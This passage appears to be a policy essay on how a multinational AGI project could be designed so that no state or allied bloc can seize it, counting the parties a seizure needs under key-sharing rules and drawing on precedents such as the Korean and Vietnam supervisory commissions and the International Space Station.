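The consultants proposed a "strategic balance" instead. The authority would put similar plants and stockpiles in many countries, so that if one nation seized those on its territory, the others would still have theirs. It would also keep stockpiles small and, where practical, in forms unsuitable for bombs. The consultants estimated that a nation that seized them would then need at least a year to make enough weapons to influence a war. The seizure would clearly warn everyone without bringing an immediate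 advantage. According to another part of the report, other nations could use that time to respond, alone or together.

The consultants applied this reasoning to their own country, the United States. Because all the main atomic plants were there, other nations had to rely on American good intentions or start secret programmes of their own.

But the report considered seizure by "any one nation", and a bloc could defeat the balance. Suppose ten countries have one plant each. A government that seizes its own plant gets a tenth of the total, but if seven allies act on the same day, they get seven-tenths, and the other three countries may be unable to resist them. To guard against this, a designer would have to balance the plants between blocs, even if that meant giving an isolated country more than its share.

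Forethought's draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI" has the same weakness. Half of the computing would be in the United States and the other half in other founding countries. That would limit what the United States could seize alone, but a bloc of all the founders would have every data centre.

The year of warning that diluted uranium provides would also be hard to reproduce in an AI project. Anyone who seized the uranium would have to process it before making a bomb. Encrypting the model weights serves a similar purpose, but a bloc with enough keys could decrypt them almost immediately. The other members might not learn of the seizure until the bloc was already running the model.

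### Who would control the AI afterwards

Defenders of an allied project can reply that the same ties make allies reluctant to betray each other. If the United States and the United Kingdom seized the project without Germany and the Netherlands, they would damage an alliance they still needed for defence and trade. Allies therefore have good reason to feel safer in the project than outsiders would. Members outside the alliance have little such reassurance, because the bloc could seize the project from them without betraying any ally.

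The bloc would also have to decide who controls the AI. Allies usually keep their promises because they want the relationship to continue, but a large enough prize could change that. Suppose an alliance is worth 100 to its leader over the coming years. The leader wouldn't break a promise for a gain of 20, but it might for a gain of 1,000, especially if its former allies could no longer retaliate. Control of very advanced AI might be that valuable, and if the junior allies realise this, they have little reason to believe a promise to share it. In a note for Forethought, MacAskill warns against assuming that governments which knew AGI was close would behave as they do today.

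A bloc's seizure of the project could end in two ways. In a shared capture, the members control the AI jointly, and none of them can use it against the others' wishes. In a capture by the leader, one government uses its allies' votes, keys or territory to get control and then shuts those allies out.

Allied members that captured the project together could not rely on trust alone. They would have to rebuild the project's safeguards among themselves, perhaps by encrypting the weights again with keys that only they held. The security methods that stop one founder from taking the model for itself could also stop one conspirator from cheating the rest. If this arrangement worked, a junior ally would have much less to fear from joining, and an outsider would have good reason to count the whole bloc as one party.

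A leader planning to exclude its allies needs their help only until it has control, so it doesn't need a workable agreement on sharing. It might get that help without telling them the plan. During a cyberattack, for example, it could ask them to move their keys temporarily to a safer site on its territory. Each ally might think it was protecting the project. An ally that suspected the truth might still comply if it depended on the leader's army. The United States excluded Britain after their wartime Quebec Agreement on nuclear cooperation, which shows that a close partner can lose access once the leader no longer needs it.

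The junior allies have some leverage. MacAskill suggests that countries could threaten to close their markets to American AI, supply chip-making equipment to China, or even attack data centres if the United States pursued AGI alone. Some of these threats would be extreme for an ally, and all would become less effective once the United States had AI capable of defeating an attack or replacing the missing supplies. An ally that fears exclusion therefore has to act before it gives up its key.

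The difference matters when designing the rules. A rule that keys must stay in their home countries, even during an emergency, would make it harder for a leader to trick its allies into handing them over, but it would not prevent a shared capture, because each ally would willingly use its own key at home.

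## Counting the independent parties a seizure needs

A project with nine allied members would be about as easy to seize as a national one if the allied governments always acted together, and much harder if they never did. A designer can compare these cases by finding the smallest number of independent parties whose cooperation is enough for a seizure. That number depends partly on the project's rules, which anyone can read, and partly on a judgement about which governments decide together.

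Researchers use a similar count for blockchains, which are shared records that many computers keep and update by agreement. *From Concept to Measurement* (2025), a survey of the field, defines the "Nakamoto coefficient" as the smallest number of entities that together control enough of a resource, such as votes, to pass the threshold for an attack. According to the survey, the count comes out too high if some of the entities share an owner or coordinate. Counting allied governments as separate parties raises the same problem, because they may coordinate.

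### The method

1. List the routes to a seizure. A route is a combination of things that together give control of the AI, such as readable model weights and enough computers to run them.
2. Find the minimal seizing coalitions for each route. A seizing coalition is a set of parties whose joint cooperation is enough, and it is minimal if it would fail as soon as any one of them dropped out.
3. Merge the members that decide together, so that each bloc becomes a single party.
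4. Count the parties in each coalition again and keep the lowest number for each route.
5. Take the cheapest route that is sufficient by itself, meaning the one with the lowest count.

A coalition has to meet every requirement of the route it takes to seize a project. Six governments with enough keys to decrypt a model still need computers to run it. But the coalition can choose its route, so if decrypting the model takes ten governments and copying it from a running machine takes one, a seizure needs only one government.

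Suppose all keys are equal, any k of them unlock the model, and a bloc holds b. If b is at least k, the bloc can seize the model alone, so the count of independent parties is one. Otherwise, the count is one plus the fewest outside parties that can supply the missing k − b keys. For example, if nine of ten keyholders belong to a united alliance, a seizure needs two independent parties when the model requires every key, but only one when nine keys are enough.

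The same rules also determine who can prevent a seizure. A blocking group is a set of parties whose refusal is enough to stop it. *The Sum of Its Parts* (Florian, Henningsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula for payment networks in which members must agree before a transaction counts. When k of n equal members must agree, any n − k + 1 of them can block. If six of nine must agree, any four can block, so a bloc that leaves only three members outside can act even if all three refuse. Raising the threshold to eight of nine would make a seizure harder, but any two members could then also stop the project's ordinary work.

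### Deciding who counts as one party

Merging members into independent parties takes the most judgement, because members can have several things in common and grouping by each gives a different count. MobileCoin, a small payment network, is a real example. Ndolo, Henningsen and Florian (2021), in *Crawling the MobileCoin Quorum System*, queried its core computers every hour for three months and found the same ten throughout. Each computer accepted a new entry only if at least seven of the other nine agreed, so eight had to agree in all.

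Seven organisations ran the ten computers. One ran three and another ran two, so at least five organisations were needed to supply the eight computers a seizure required. Seven of the computers were in the Netherlands, so two countries were enough. Microsoft's data centres hosted nine, so one hosting company was enough. The number of independent parties was therefore eight if each computer counted separately, five if they were grouped by operator, two if by country and one if by host. Ndolo and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that Microsoft would take control of the machines. The concentration also seems to have been unplanned. The network required processors with a special security feature that few cloud companies offered.

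Few companies can run very large data centres, so the governments in an AI project could end up depending on the same one. Nine governments might each hold a key but store all nine keys with one American cloud provider. A plot that went through the provider would then need only that one party to obtain them all.

The right unit also depends on whether the attacker is a thief, who must steal keys, or a conspirator, who must persuade people or governments. *How Many Keys Must a Quantum Computer Break* (Halataei, 2026) studies an attacker who steals signing keys one at a time from networks such as Ethereum, a large blockchain. In 2025 Ethereum began to let operators combine their deposits under fewer keys. The number of keys an attacker would need to disrupt the network fell from about 465,000 to 7,682, although the same organisations were still running it.

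An AI project could use the same difference to make theft harder. *Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing* (2019) describes a "compartmented" scheme in which each group splits its share of a key among its own members. Suppose six governments must combine their shares, and each splits its share among five officials, any three of whom can rebuild it. A thief would have to steal from eighteen officials, but a conspirator would still have to persuade only six governments, because each could order its own officials to cooperate. Similarly, Aarne and Petrie argue that a state could divide its votes among several independent representatives, but would probably want to force them to vote as a bloc.

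### MacAskill's nine founders

The "Intelsat for AGI" design is detailed enough to apply the method to. The numbers that follow are calculated from the text Forethought published, and MacAskill does not give them.

The model weights are the simplest case. Two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, must agree to decrypt them. If every founder decides separately, a seizure needs six independent parties. If the Five Eyes countries act together, they count as one party with five shares and need one more share, so a seizure needs two parties. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany could supply that share, so the seizure is blocked only if all four refuse. If six or more founders act together, a seizure needs only one party.

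Recruiting any one of four partners is much easier than recruiting a particular one. If each of the four independently has a 30 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 76 per cent.

The count is also two if the five founders in NATO (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, the Netherlands and Germany) act together. The potential blockers are then Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. If the Five Eyes and NATO founders all act together, they form a bloc of seven and the count is one. The design therefore keeps the count above one only if at least four founders stay out of the largest bloc.

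The United States' voting power depends on who buys the project's shares. With 52 per cent of the equity, it can carry ordinary decisions alone but not major ones, which need two-thirds of the votes. However, if companies, which get no votes, bought all of the 23 per cent that is for sale, only the other 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes. The United States would then have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 per cent, just over two-thirds. The same would be true before any of the 23 per cent was sold, if unsold shares carry no votes.

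The United States would lose this two-thirds majority once countries held more than one of the 23 points. However, under the draft treaty, excluding a willing new member is a major decision, so while the United States had two-thirds of the votes, it could keep new members out and preserve its majority.

Leaving out shares that cannot vote can also raise the number of parties needed. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) examines a cryptocurrency whose holders vote on how to run it. Leaving out addresses that could not vote raised the number of holders needed for a decision from one to two, so the largest holder must have been one of the excluded addresses. In MacAskill's design, the largest holder can vote, and leaving out the companies increases its share of the vote.

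The draft treaty also leaves out the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree to major decisions. With that requirement, the United States needs at least five other founders, so the count is at least six if the founders act separately and at least two if the Five Eyes act together. Without it, and with only 77 points voting, the count is one. A coalition that has to pass several tests at once needs at least as many parties as the hardest test requires. The Council of the European Union, where member governments vote on EU laws, also combines several tests, and *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) models its main voting rule as a combination of three weighted votes.

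MacAskill leaves open whether one founder can use the kill switches alone. If one can, and it acts before anyone copies the model elsewhere, a seizure needs the cooperation of all nine founders, or of five parties if the Five Eyes act as one. The kill switches could then raise the number of parties a seizure needs more than anything else in the design. If shutting down the data centres takes a majority of founders, the four outside the Five Eyes cannot do it, and the kill switches could leave that number unchanged.

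| Route in MacAskill's design | Parties needed if all founders are separate | Parties needed if the Five Eyes are united |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypting the weights with the founders' shares | 6 | 2 |
| The same, if any one founder can use the kill switches in time | 9 | 5 |
| A major decision that also needs two-thirds of the founders | At least 6 | At least 2 |
| A major decision under the draft treaty, if only 77 points vote | 1 | 1 |
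| Copying a readable model from a running machine in an American data centre | 1 | 1 |

The two routes with a count of one may not be enough for a seizure. A board vote cannot make Germany hand over its share of a key, though it might change how the project stores its next model. Copying a running model could be impossible if the hardware is secure enough, but nobody has built and tested such a system for this purpose. The table may also leave out some routes. MacAskill suggests hiring a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to build the AI. If the contractor's engineers can read the weights during training, a government with legal power over the contractor may not need the founders' keys.

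A designer should probably start with those routes. If the United States can copy the model without help, requiring seven founders instead of six to decrypt it makes the project no safer from the United States.

### A seat, a veto and two kinds of cap

If all nine founders might act together, the project needs a party outside their alliances. The obvious candidate is a rival, a state that expects to lose if the bloc seizes the project. How much a rival helps depends on what the project's rules allow it to do.

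Giving a rival an ordinary seat achieves little. With ten founders, the two-thirds threshold rounds up to seven, so nine united allies still have more than enough shares and the number of independent parties needed stays at one. The seat helps if only the Five Eyes are united, because they then need two other founders instead of one, which raises the number from two to three. Any independent tenth member would have the same effect, whether or not it was a rival.

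Aarne and Petrie recognise this danger in a system where a fixed number of votes can change the rules for AI chips. Other states could collude against any major state that cannot block a change by itself. If there were ten votes in total and a change required seven, a state would need four votes to be safe. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to negotiate for something close to a veto.

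Giving the rival a veto raises the number of independent parties a seizure needs to two, even if all nine allies are united. Designers can build the veto into the key itself. *Hash function based secret sharing scheme designs* (2011) describes a scheme that requires at least one participant from every group as well as a minimum number overall. Here the nine allies would form one group and the rival the other, and unlocking the model would require seven shares, with at least one from each group. The allies could not unlock it even by pooling all nine of their shares. The main practical drawback is that the rival could also refuse to unlock the model for legitimate work.

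A nationality cap limits how many keyholders can come from one country. Suppose a project has 20 keyholders, any 12 of whom can authorise a change to the model, and no country may supply more than 20 per cent of them, or four people. If keyholders do what their governments tell them, a seizure needs at least three countries. But if all the countries are allies that decide together, it needs only one independent party. A stricter cap would not change this, because even with a limit of one keyholder per country, twelve allied countries would still be one party.

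A cap on the allies' combined share of keyholders addresses bloc capture directly. If they may supply no more than 40 per cent of the 20 keyholders, they have at most eight of the 12 signatures a seizure needs and must get at least four from outside. One outside country with four keyholders could supply them, so a seizure needs two independent parties, the bloc and that country.

The cap has to apply to every bloc, though. If the allies hold eight of the 20 places, other countries hold 12, which is exactly enough to authorise a change. If those countries formed a bloc, they could seize the project without the allies. If each bloc is limited to 40 per cent of the places, there must be at least three blocs, and none can act alone.

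| Rule | Parties needed if every country decides separately | Parties needed if all allies decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Nine allied founders, six shares needed | 6 | 1 |
| A rival gets a tenth seat, seven shares needed | 7 | 1 |
| The rival also gets a veto | 7 | 2 |
| 20 keyholders, 12 signatures needed, at most four from any country | 3 | 1 |
| The same, with at most eight from any bloc | 3 | 2 |

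If all signatures count equally, the minimum number of parties needed for a seizure is the signature threshold divided by the most signatures one party may hold, rounded up. With a threshold of twelve and a maximum of eight per bloc, the result is 1.5, which rounds up to two blocs. To require three, the project would have to limit each bloc to five keyholders, because two blocs would then have only ten signatures.

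The table also shows why a national cap can be weak when all the members are allies. A plotter would have to involve at least three governments, but those governments already work together. Adding the bloc cap leaves the minimum at three but forces a united alliance to find a partner outside it. The bloc cap's weakness is that somebody has to define the blocs in advance, and governments would argue about which countries belong in which.

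### When allies act together only some of the time

Merging treats a group of governments as either completely united or completely separate. Real alliances are somewhere in between, and even a small chance that their members will act together can matter a great deal.

Suppose a seizure needs six particular governments, and each has a 10 per cent chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that all six join is one in a million. Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that they decide as a group, perhaps because a crisis leads them to adopt a common policy, and that the group then has the same 10 per cent chance of joining. The overall chance is now about one in fifty. These numbers are illustrative, but the risk is about 20,000 times higher even though no government has become more willing to join.

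Nearly all of that risk comes from the cases in which the governments decide together. If the chance of their doing so were only 1 per cent, the risk would be about one in a thousand. Letting any six of the nine founders decrypt the model, as MacAskill's design does, makes little difference. The chance that at least six join a seizure is about one in 16,000 if the nine decide independently, but about one in fifty again if there is a 20 per cent chance that all nine decide together.

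Adding more allies does not help much either. If a seizure needed twelve governments instead of six, and all twelve had the same 20 per cent chance of deciding as one, the risk would still be one in fifty. Adding one government that decides independently, also with a 10 per cent chance of joining, would cut the risk to about one in 500. Adding a rival might cut it further, because a rival would have more reason to refuse if it saw the allies preparing to act.

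It is better to give the count for each plausible bloc, and estimate how often that bloc would act together, than to average the counts. In the example with six governments, the count has an 80 per cent chance of being six and a 20 per cent chance of being one, so the average is five. The chance that five independent governments would all join is one in 100,000, which understates the risk by a factor of 2,000.

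### Measuring voting power with blocs

Political scientists and mathematicians use a more elaborate measure called a power index, which shows how much a member can affect the outcome of a vote. This may differ greatly from the member's share of the votes. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) gives an example in which three members have four, two and one votes, and a decision needs four. The largest member has all the power, and the other two have none, although they hold three of the seven votes. In MacAskill's design, the smaller founders would likewise have votes but no power on ordinary decisions.

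A member's score on the Shapley–Shubik index, one of the best-known measures of voting power, is the share of all possible joining orders in which that member turns a losing group into a winning one. The basic version ignores alliances. In 1977 Owen introduced "a priori unions", groups of members that tend to cooperate, which the analyst specifies in advance. The unions first bargain with each other as if each were a single voter, and the members of each union then divide its influence among themselves. The first stage, called the quotient game, is the same as the merging step in the counting method.

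Six of the nine founders must agree. If they all act separately, each has one-ninth of the power, so the Five Eyes have 56 per cent between them. If the Five Eyes act as a bloc, their share rises to 80 per cent, although they hold no more keys than before, and the share of each of the other four founders drops from 11 per cent to 5.

Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues applied unions to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Its member countries' votes reflect their financial contributions. Countries vote individually on the Board of Governors, but a smaller Executive Board of 25 directors makes the daily decisions, and each director casts all the votes of a group of countries called a constituency. The researchers treated the constituencies as unions, using the arrangements of March 2025 and a simple majority.

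An index based on work by Felsenthal assumes that only the smallest possible winning groups form, because fewer partners means a larger share for each. The smallest winning group has nine countries on the Board of Governors and seven constituencies on the Executive Board. The number of countries with any power by this measure falls from 77 to 38, out of 188 in the study. The United States, Japan, China and Germany become more dominant, with almost four times as much power as France or the United Kingdom. Some countries with few votes, including Guatemala and Colombia, gain influence because their constituencies are useful partners. Similarly, a small ally might have more influence inside a bloc than outside it, which would give it another reason to join.

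The researchers knew which countries belonged to each IMF voting group because the IMF publishes its constituencies and each director must cast the group's votes together. There is no public list of governments that would cooperate in seizing an AI project. Felsenthal's assumption that governments prefer the fewest partners may also be wrong for a plot. A government might prefer ten partners it trusts to nine that include an enemy, so a country with no power by this measure could still be an important accomplice.

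Different indices can also give very different results for the same rules. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) finds that a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council has about 100 times as much power as a non-permanent member by one index, 10 times by another and 2.5 times by a third. The results also vary for the merged version of MacAskill's rule, under which the united Five Eyes have 16 times as much power as each of the other founders by the Shapley–Shubik index, but only four times as much by Felsenthal's.

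Part of the disagreement is about what power means. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* distinguishes influence over the outcome from a second idea of power, usually understood as a member's expected share of what the winners gain. Influence matters more for judging whether an outsider can stop a seizure, while the expected share matters more for judging whether an ally would want to take part. For assessing the safety of a joint project, a simple count of the parties a plotter must win over is often more useful than either.

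A power index can completely miss how many independent parties a seizure needs. Abe points out that a rule requiring all nine members to agree and a rule requiring five of nine have the same concentration of power, since all members are equal under both. Yet one member can stop a seizure under the first rule, while it takes five to stop one under the second. Counting the parties distinguishes the two rules, but the count is only as accurate as the list of routes to a seizure, and it doesn't measure whether the other members would notice a seizure in time to respond.

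The count also treats all parties alike. A united Five Eyes needs one more founder under the six-of-nine rule, and a united group of nine allies needs the rival under a rival veto, so the count is two in both cases. But the Five Eyes could offer Germany or Japan military protection, trade or a share of the AI, and could try another founder if the first refused. The nine allies could ask only the rival, which would have the most to lose.

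## The case for giving rival states critical roles

An ally may refuse to help with a seizure because its courts forbid it, its voters would object or its prime minister thinks it wrong. A generous offer or a frightening crisis can overcome any of these reasons. A rival state's refusal is more dependable because helping would hurt it.

Suppose a bloc would gain 100 from seizing the project but needs a key held by an ally, which would lose 10 through damaged relationships. The bloc can offer the ally 20 and keep most of the gain. If the key belongs instead to a rival that would lose 150, the bloc would have to offer more than it stands to gain. If the rival would lose only 60, a bargain is possible, but the rival would have to trust the bloc to keep its promise after becoming strong enough to break it. A rival can therefore be relied on to refuse as long as its loss exceeds whatever the bloc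 can credibly promise. The Soviet Union used similar reasoning when it objected to the Baruch Plan, under which it expected to be outvoted.

### Watching, working, voting and holding a key

A project could include a rival in several ways, and most of them would not stop a united bloc.

| Rival's role | What the rival can do | How a bloc could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Inspect records and warn its government | Keep the plan out of the records, or expel the observers on the day |
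| Staff post | Notice things that observers don't see, and refuse to do its own part | Give the work to someone else |
| Vote | Help to defeat a resolution | Outvote the rival, or act without a resolution |
| Key | Stop the model from running or changing | Run a copy on machines that don't need the key |

An observer, an employee and a board member all need other people to act on what they say. A warning helps only if the rival's government can respond in time, and security vetting may keep the rival's citizens away from the most sensitive work. An ordinary vote can't stop nine united allies who already have enough votes without it. But if the machines need a key that the rival holds, the rival can shut them down by withholding it, whatever the other members think.

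A key offers more protection if the project needs it often. Belfield describes "multiparty control", in which the chips for a training run start only after every party has approved the work cryptographically, and he compares this to distributing a veto. This would stop the bloc from starting a run in secret, but once an approved run had finished, the bloc could misuse the resulting model without further approval. To prevent that, the chips would have to require fresh approval at regular intervals.

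### Approver states

Aarne and Petrie have designed such a system. The security processor they would add to AI chips would also enforce rules, for example by blocking the training of models above a certain size unless they had passed safety checks.

In the basic version, a few major states or groups of states are "approvers". The manufacturer builds into the processor a code for checking each approver's signature. The processor accepts new rules only if all the approvers have signed them. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, perhaps three months, and a chip with expired rules locks down. A majority of the approvers can extend the existing rules, so no single approver can shut down every chip by refusing to sign.

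The main alternative is to let a majority or supermajority of states change the rules, but this would expose any state without blocking power to the collusion that Aarne and Petrie fear. The other states might write rules that slow down the type of chip or model that state mainly uses, either out of political hostility or to force it to share its technology. Nobody has a clear way to guarantee neutral rules.

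Requiring every approver's signature lets whichever approver is least worried about the danger block a new safety rule, and agreement takes longer as the number of approvers grows. The power to extend old rules can also be abused. If there are three approvers and an extension needs two, any two can refuse to sign and make demands of the third. If one signature were enough, an approver could publicly accept stricter rules while secretly keeping some of its own chips on the old ones.

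Aarne and Petrie also give an argument for the supermajority. It would let the other states overrule, and so restrain, any state that is becoming too powerful, and states might agree to this if they were unsure which of them that would be. In a joint project, however, they might have a fairly good idea which state it would be. The smaller allies could see a supermajority rule as protection against the United States, while a lone rival would expect the allies to use their votes against it.

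The hardware is a further difficulty. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that chips with the processor built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of design to displace ordinary chips in the most advanced AI work. Adding the processor to existing chips would be faster, but it might be easier for an attacker to detach. As long as ordinary chips are plentiful, a bloc with a readable copy of the weights can run the model on those chips and ignore the rival's key.

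### A veto over training

A draft treaty published in November 2025 would give two rivals a veto over each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The treaty would restrict AI development worldwide rather than set up a joint project.

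An Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China, would decide by consensus. Each member could also veto decisions by the technical body that administered the treaty. The treaty would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Runs that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes.

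Deadlock does little harm in this design. If the two governments disagree about a proposed change, it fails and the restrictions continue, which is what Scher and colleagues want. In an emergency, though, the head of the technical body could change some limits for thirty days without waiting for either government. Deadlock in a joint project could leave the members unable to use an AI they had spent a fortune building, so they would have much more reason to resent the veto. The draft is still a useful worked example of how rivals could share control of a training run. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

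### Khrushchev's troika

In September 1960, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed that rivals share the office of United Nations Secretary-General. Three officials, one each from the Western, socialist and neutral states, would replace Dag Hammarskjöld, whom Khrushchev accused of using the UN peacekeeping force in the Congo to help the West. People called the plan the troika, after the Russian carriage drawn by three horses.

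Khrushchev complained that no individual could be neutral between the blocs. His opponents replied that requiring three officials to agree would paralyse the United Nations, since the Soviet Union would have a veto over daily administration as well as in the Security Council. Hammarskjöld refused to resign, and the proposal failed to win enough support. After he died in a plane crash in September 1961, Moscow accepted a single successor, U Thant of Burma, a country in neither bloc.

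Nobody tried the troika, so its rejection shows only that most governments disliked the idea. The outcome of the dispute is a more useful precedent. Because the Security Council recommends each Secretary-General, the Soviet Union could block a candidate it distrusted, but it couldn't block the everyday decisions of whoever took office. A joint project could likewise let a rival veto the appointment of a director or keyholder but not interfere with that person's work afterward. This would protect the rival only as long as the person stayed independent.

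### The commissions in Korea and Vietnam

The 1953 armistice that ended the fighting in Korea created a supervisory body split evenly between the two sides' nominees. This Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was meant to check that neither side brought in extra troops or weapons (Jonsson, 2006, *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*). "Neutral" meant only that a country's forces had not fought in Korea. The American-led United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet allies. Each inspection team was split the same way, and nobody could break a tie.

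In October 1953 the UN Command asked for an inspection of Uiju airfield, where it suspected North Korea of having smuggled in fighter aircraft. The commission's Polish and Czechoslovak members at first refused to send a team. When inspectors eventually arrived, they found no containers of aircraft, and the base commander would not show them the records that might have revealed when the base's fighters had arrived. The two halves of the commission could not agree on a report, so they did not send one.

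By May 1956 the UN Command was complaining that it had filed 1,969 reports of arriving equipment while the North had filed 162, none of which mentioned aircraft. The UN Command suspended inspections in the South, and in June the commission withdrew its teams from both sides. The British government blamed a Chinese and North Korean policy of "systematic frustration", according to Hansard (1956), the record of debates in Parliament.

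Jonsson faults both sides. From April 1954 inspectors in the South could no longer see original documents either, and the South Korean police chief told the Polish and Czechoslovak members that he couldn't guarantee their safety. The armistice allowed changes only by mutual agreement, so the UN Command broke it by suspending the inspections. A year later the Command also set aside the ban on new weapons.

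The even split protected North Korea from an embarrassing report, but it couldn't prevent either side from rearming, because the commission didn't physically control the weapons. Its members had something like votes, but nobody needed their permission to unload a ship. The Korean case is therefore good evidence that rivals will obstruct shared inspections, but weak evidence about what would happen if a rival held a key the machines required.

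North Korea had little confidence in the friendly members it had chosen. The Romanian diplomatic message *Telegram from Pyongyang to Bucharest* (Wilson Center, 1967) cites a Czech official who said the North was stopping even the Czechoslovak and Polish delegations from investigating incidents. Loyalties also changed. Olsa (2013), then the Czech ambassador in Seoul, recounts that North Korea told the Czech delegation to leave in January 1993, after Czechoslovakia had become a democracy and begun to seek NATO membership. If a treaty gives a key to a named state, that state could later join the bloc the key was meant to restrain.

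The Geneva agreements of 1954 created a commission for Vietnam in which India could break ties. According to Clemson University, communist Poland, anti-communist Canada and neutral India each supplied a third of the staff, and India chaired. The study *Peacekeeping and foreign policy* (1980) calls this kind of body a troika, because it represents the three main ideological camps. Most recommendations needed only a majority, but decisions about violations that might restart the war had to be unanimous. Members who disagreed could submit separate reports.

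In June 1962 the commission issued a special report finding violations by both North and South Vietnam. Poland dissented, and India published a refutation of the dissent, as the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records. India, the neutral member, had made it possible to publish findings that one side disliked, which Korea's evenly split commission could not do.

Publishing the findings did not stop the war. According to the Government of Canada's *International Commissions for Supervision and Control (ICSC)*, the commission had some early success in easing the transfer of power from France, but after that there was more frustration than satisfaction. A separate body of French and North Vietnamese officials was supposed to correct the problems that inspectors found, but its two sides wanted different things and it achieved little. The inspectors withdrew completely from the North in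 February 1965, the month American bombing there began. The commission's replacement, set up in 1973, returned to an even split, with Hungary and Poland on one side and Canada and Indonesia on the other, but Canada left within months.

### The International Space Station

For most of the International Space Station's life, neither Russia nor the United States could easily have run it without the other. They run it with European countries, Japan and Canada under a 1998 agreement, which gives the United States the lead but leaves each partner in control of the parts it supplies. Russian engines have provided most of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit. American equipment generates much of the electricity and normally keeps the station pointing the right way.

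Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested this arrangement. Dmitry Rogozin, who then led the Russian space agency, responded to American sanctions by asking who would save the station from an uncontrolled fall if cooperation ended. But NASA and the Russian agency kept operating the station together, and in July 2022 they agreed to carry each other's crew members. Rogozin's successor announced that month that Russia would leave after 2024, but it later agreed to stay until 2028.

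The International Space Station is better evidence for shared control than either commission, since the partnership survived a war in which the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia. But a bloc might gain a great deal by seizing advanced AI, while neither partner could have gained much by seizing the station, and both would have lost it if they had stopped cooperating.

The United States also worked to reduce its dependence. American cargo spacecraft raised the station's orbit in 2022 and 2024, and NASA hired SpaceX to build a vehicle that will bring the station down safely at the end of its life. Members of an AI project could likewise reduce their dependence on a rival keyholder by quietly building data centres that didn't need its key.

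### Deadlock and blackmail

A rival with a key can refuse to use it for reasons unrelated to a seizure. It might demand an end to sanctions, or hold back approval until its own AI programme had caught up. If a shutdown cost the other members 10 billion dollars a week and the rival only 1 billion, the rival would be under less pressure to settle. Aarne and Petrie identify a worse possibility, in which an approver bypasses the controls on its own chips and then refuses to sign anything, so that everyone else's chips lock down.

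A narrower veto would reduce this danger. The project could require the rival's consent to retrain a model, weaken its safeguards or move its weights, but let models that every party had already approved keep running. Petrie and Aarne suggest that different kinds of update could need approval from different parties, which would let the project build such a rule into the chips. Aarne and Petrie also propose that chips fall back to a restricted set of permitted uses if their rules expire, though they think early hardware would struggle to support this.

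However, a bloc might not need to retrain an approved model or move its weights to use it against the rival, because the model might already be able to plan cyberattacks or design weapons. A veto that covered those uses would be safer, but it would also give the rival more opportunities for blackmail. The Vietnam commission's unanimity rule was a kind of narrow veto. It applied only to the gravest violations, on which the members were least likely to agree.

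Another option is to give a key to a neutral state, one that belongs to neither alliance and depends on neither side. It would have less reason than a rival to steal the technology or sabotage the project. But it would also have less to lose from a seizure, so the bloc might find it easier to bribe or intimidate. A neutral state may also tire of the job. Sweden's ambassador told the United Nations in December 1954 that its open-ended task in Korea was a burden for a small country, although Sweden later resisted American pressure to withdraw.

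A project could combine the two. Suppose that a rival and a neutral each have a 10 per cent chance of joining a seizure and a 20 per cent chance of blocking a legitimate request, and that they decide independently:

| Signatures needed from outside the bloc | Chance that a seizure gets them | Chance that a legitimate request fails |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's | 10% | 20% |
| Either the rival's or the neutral's | 19% | 4% |
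| Both | 1% | 36% |

These probabilities are invented, and a real rival would probably be less willing than a neutral state to join a seizure and more willing to obstruct. The project could use the second rule for routine work, where delay is the main danger, and the third for changes that are hard to reverse.

### Theft and democratic control

A government must learn something about a training run to approve it sensibly, whereas holding part of a key need not reveal anything about the model the key unlocks. The inspectors in Scher and colleagues' draft could examine the code and data on site and could not take storage devices away, but they would still remember what they saw. The Americans accused the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations in Korea of spying, and a joint AI project would offer far more valuable secrets.

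Excluding a rival doesn't keep out its spies, however. Belfield mentions Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. A rival would learn more with its own inspectors in the building, but its spies would be trying to get in even if it were excluded.

A veto would also give an authoritarian government influence over AI that people in democracies use. The government might refuse to approve any model that criticised its leaders or helped its citizens evade censorship. For MacAskill and others who want a coalition of democracies, this would defeat part of the coalition's purpose. A rival with only a veto could not order the AI to do anything, but developers would learn from repeated refusals what to leave out.

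Theft and military use are also why Belfield calls a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable". Adversaries do work together on the space station and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but he regards these as mainly scientific projects. He wrote this in 2024, and the proposals reported from the 2026 G7 lunch suggest that a joint project has not become politically easier since.

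### Leaving the rival outside

Belfield would keep the rival out of the project but give it some evidence of what the project was doing. An allied project would need to assess risks and test its models anyway, and it could share redacted results with the rival. If the rival saw something alarming, it could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks, a blockade or the threat of military strikes. That would restrain the bloc even though the rival had no key to withhold and no staff inside the project.

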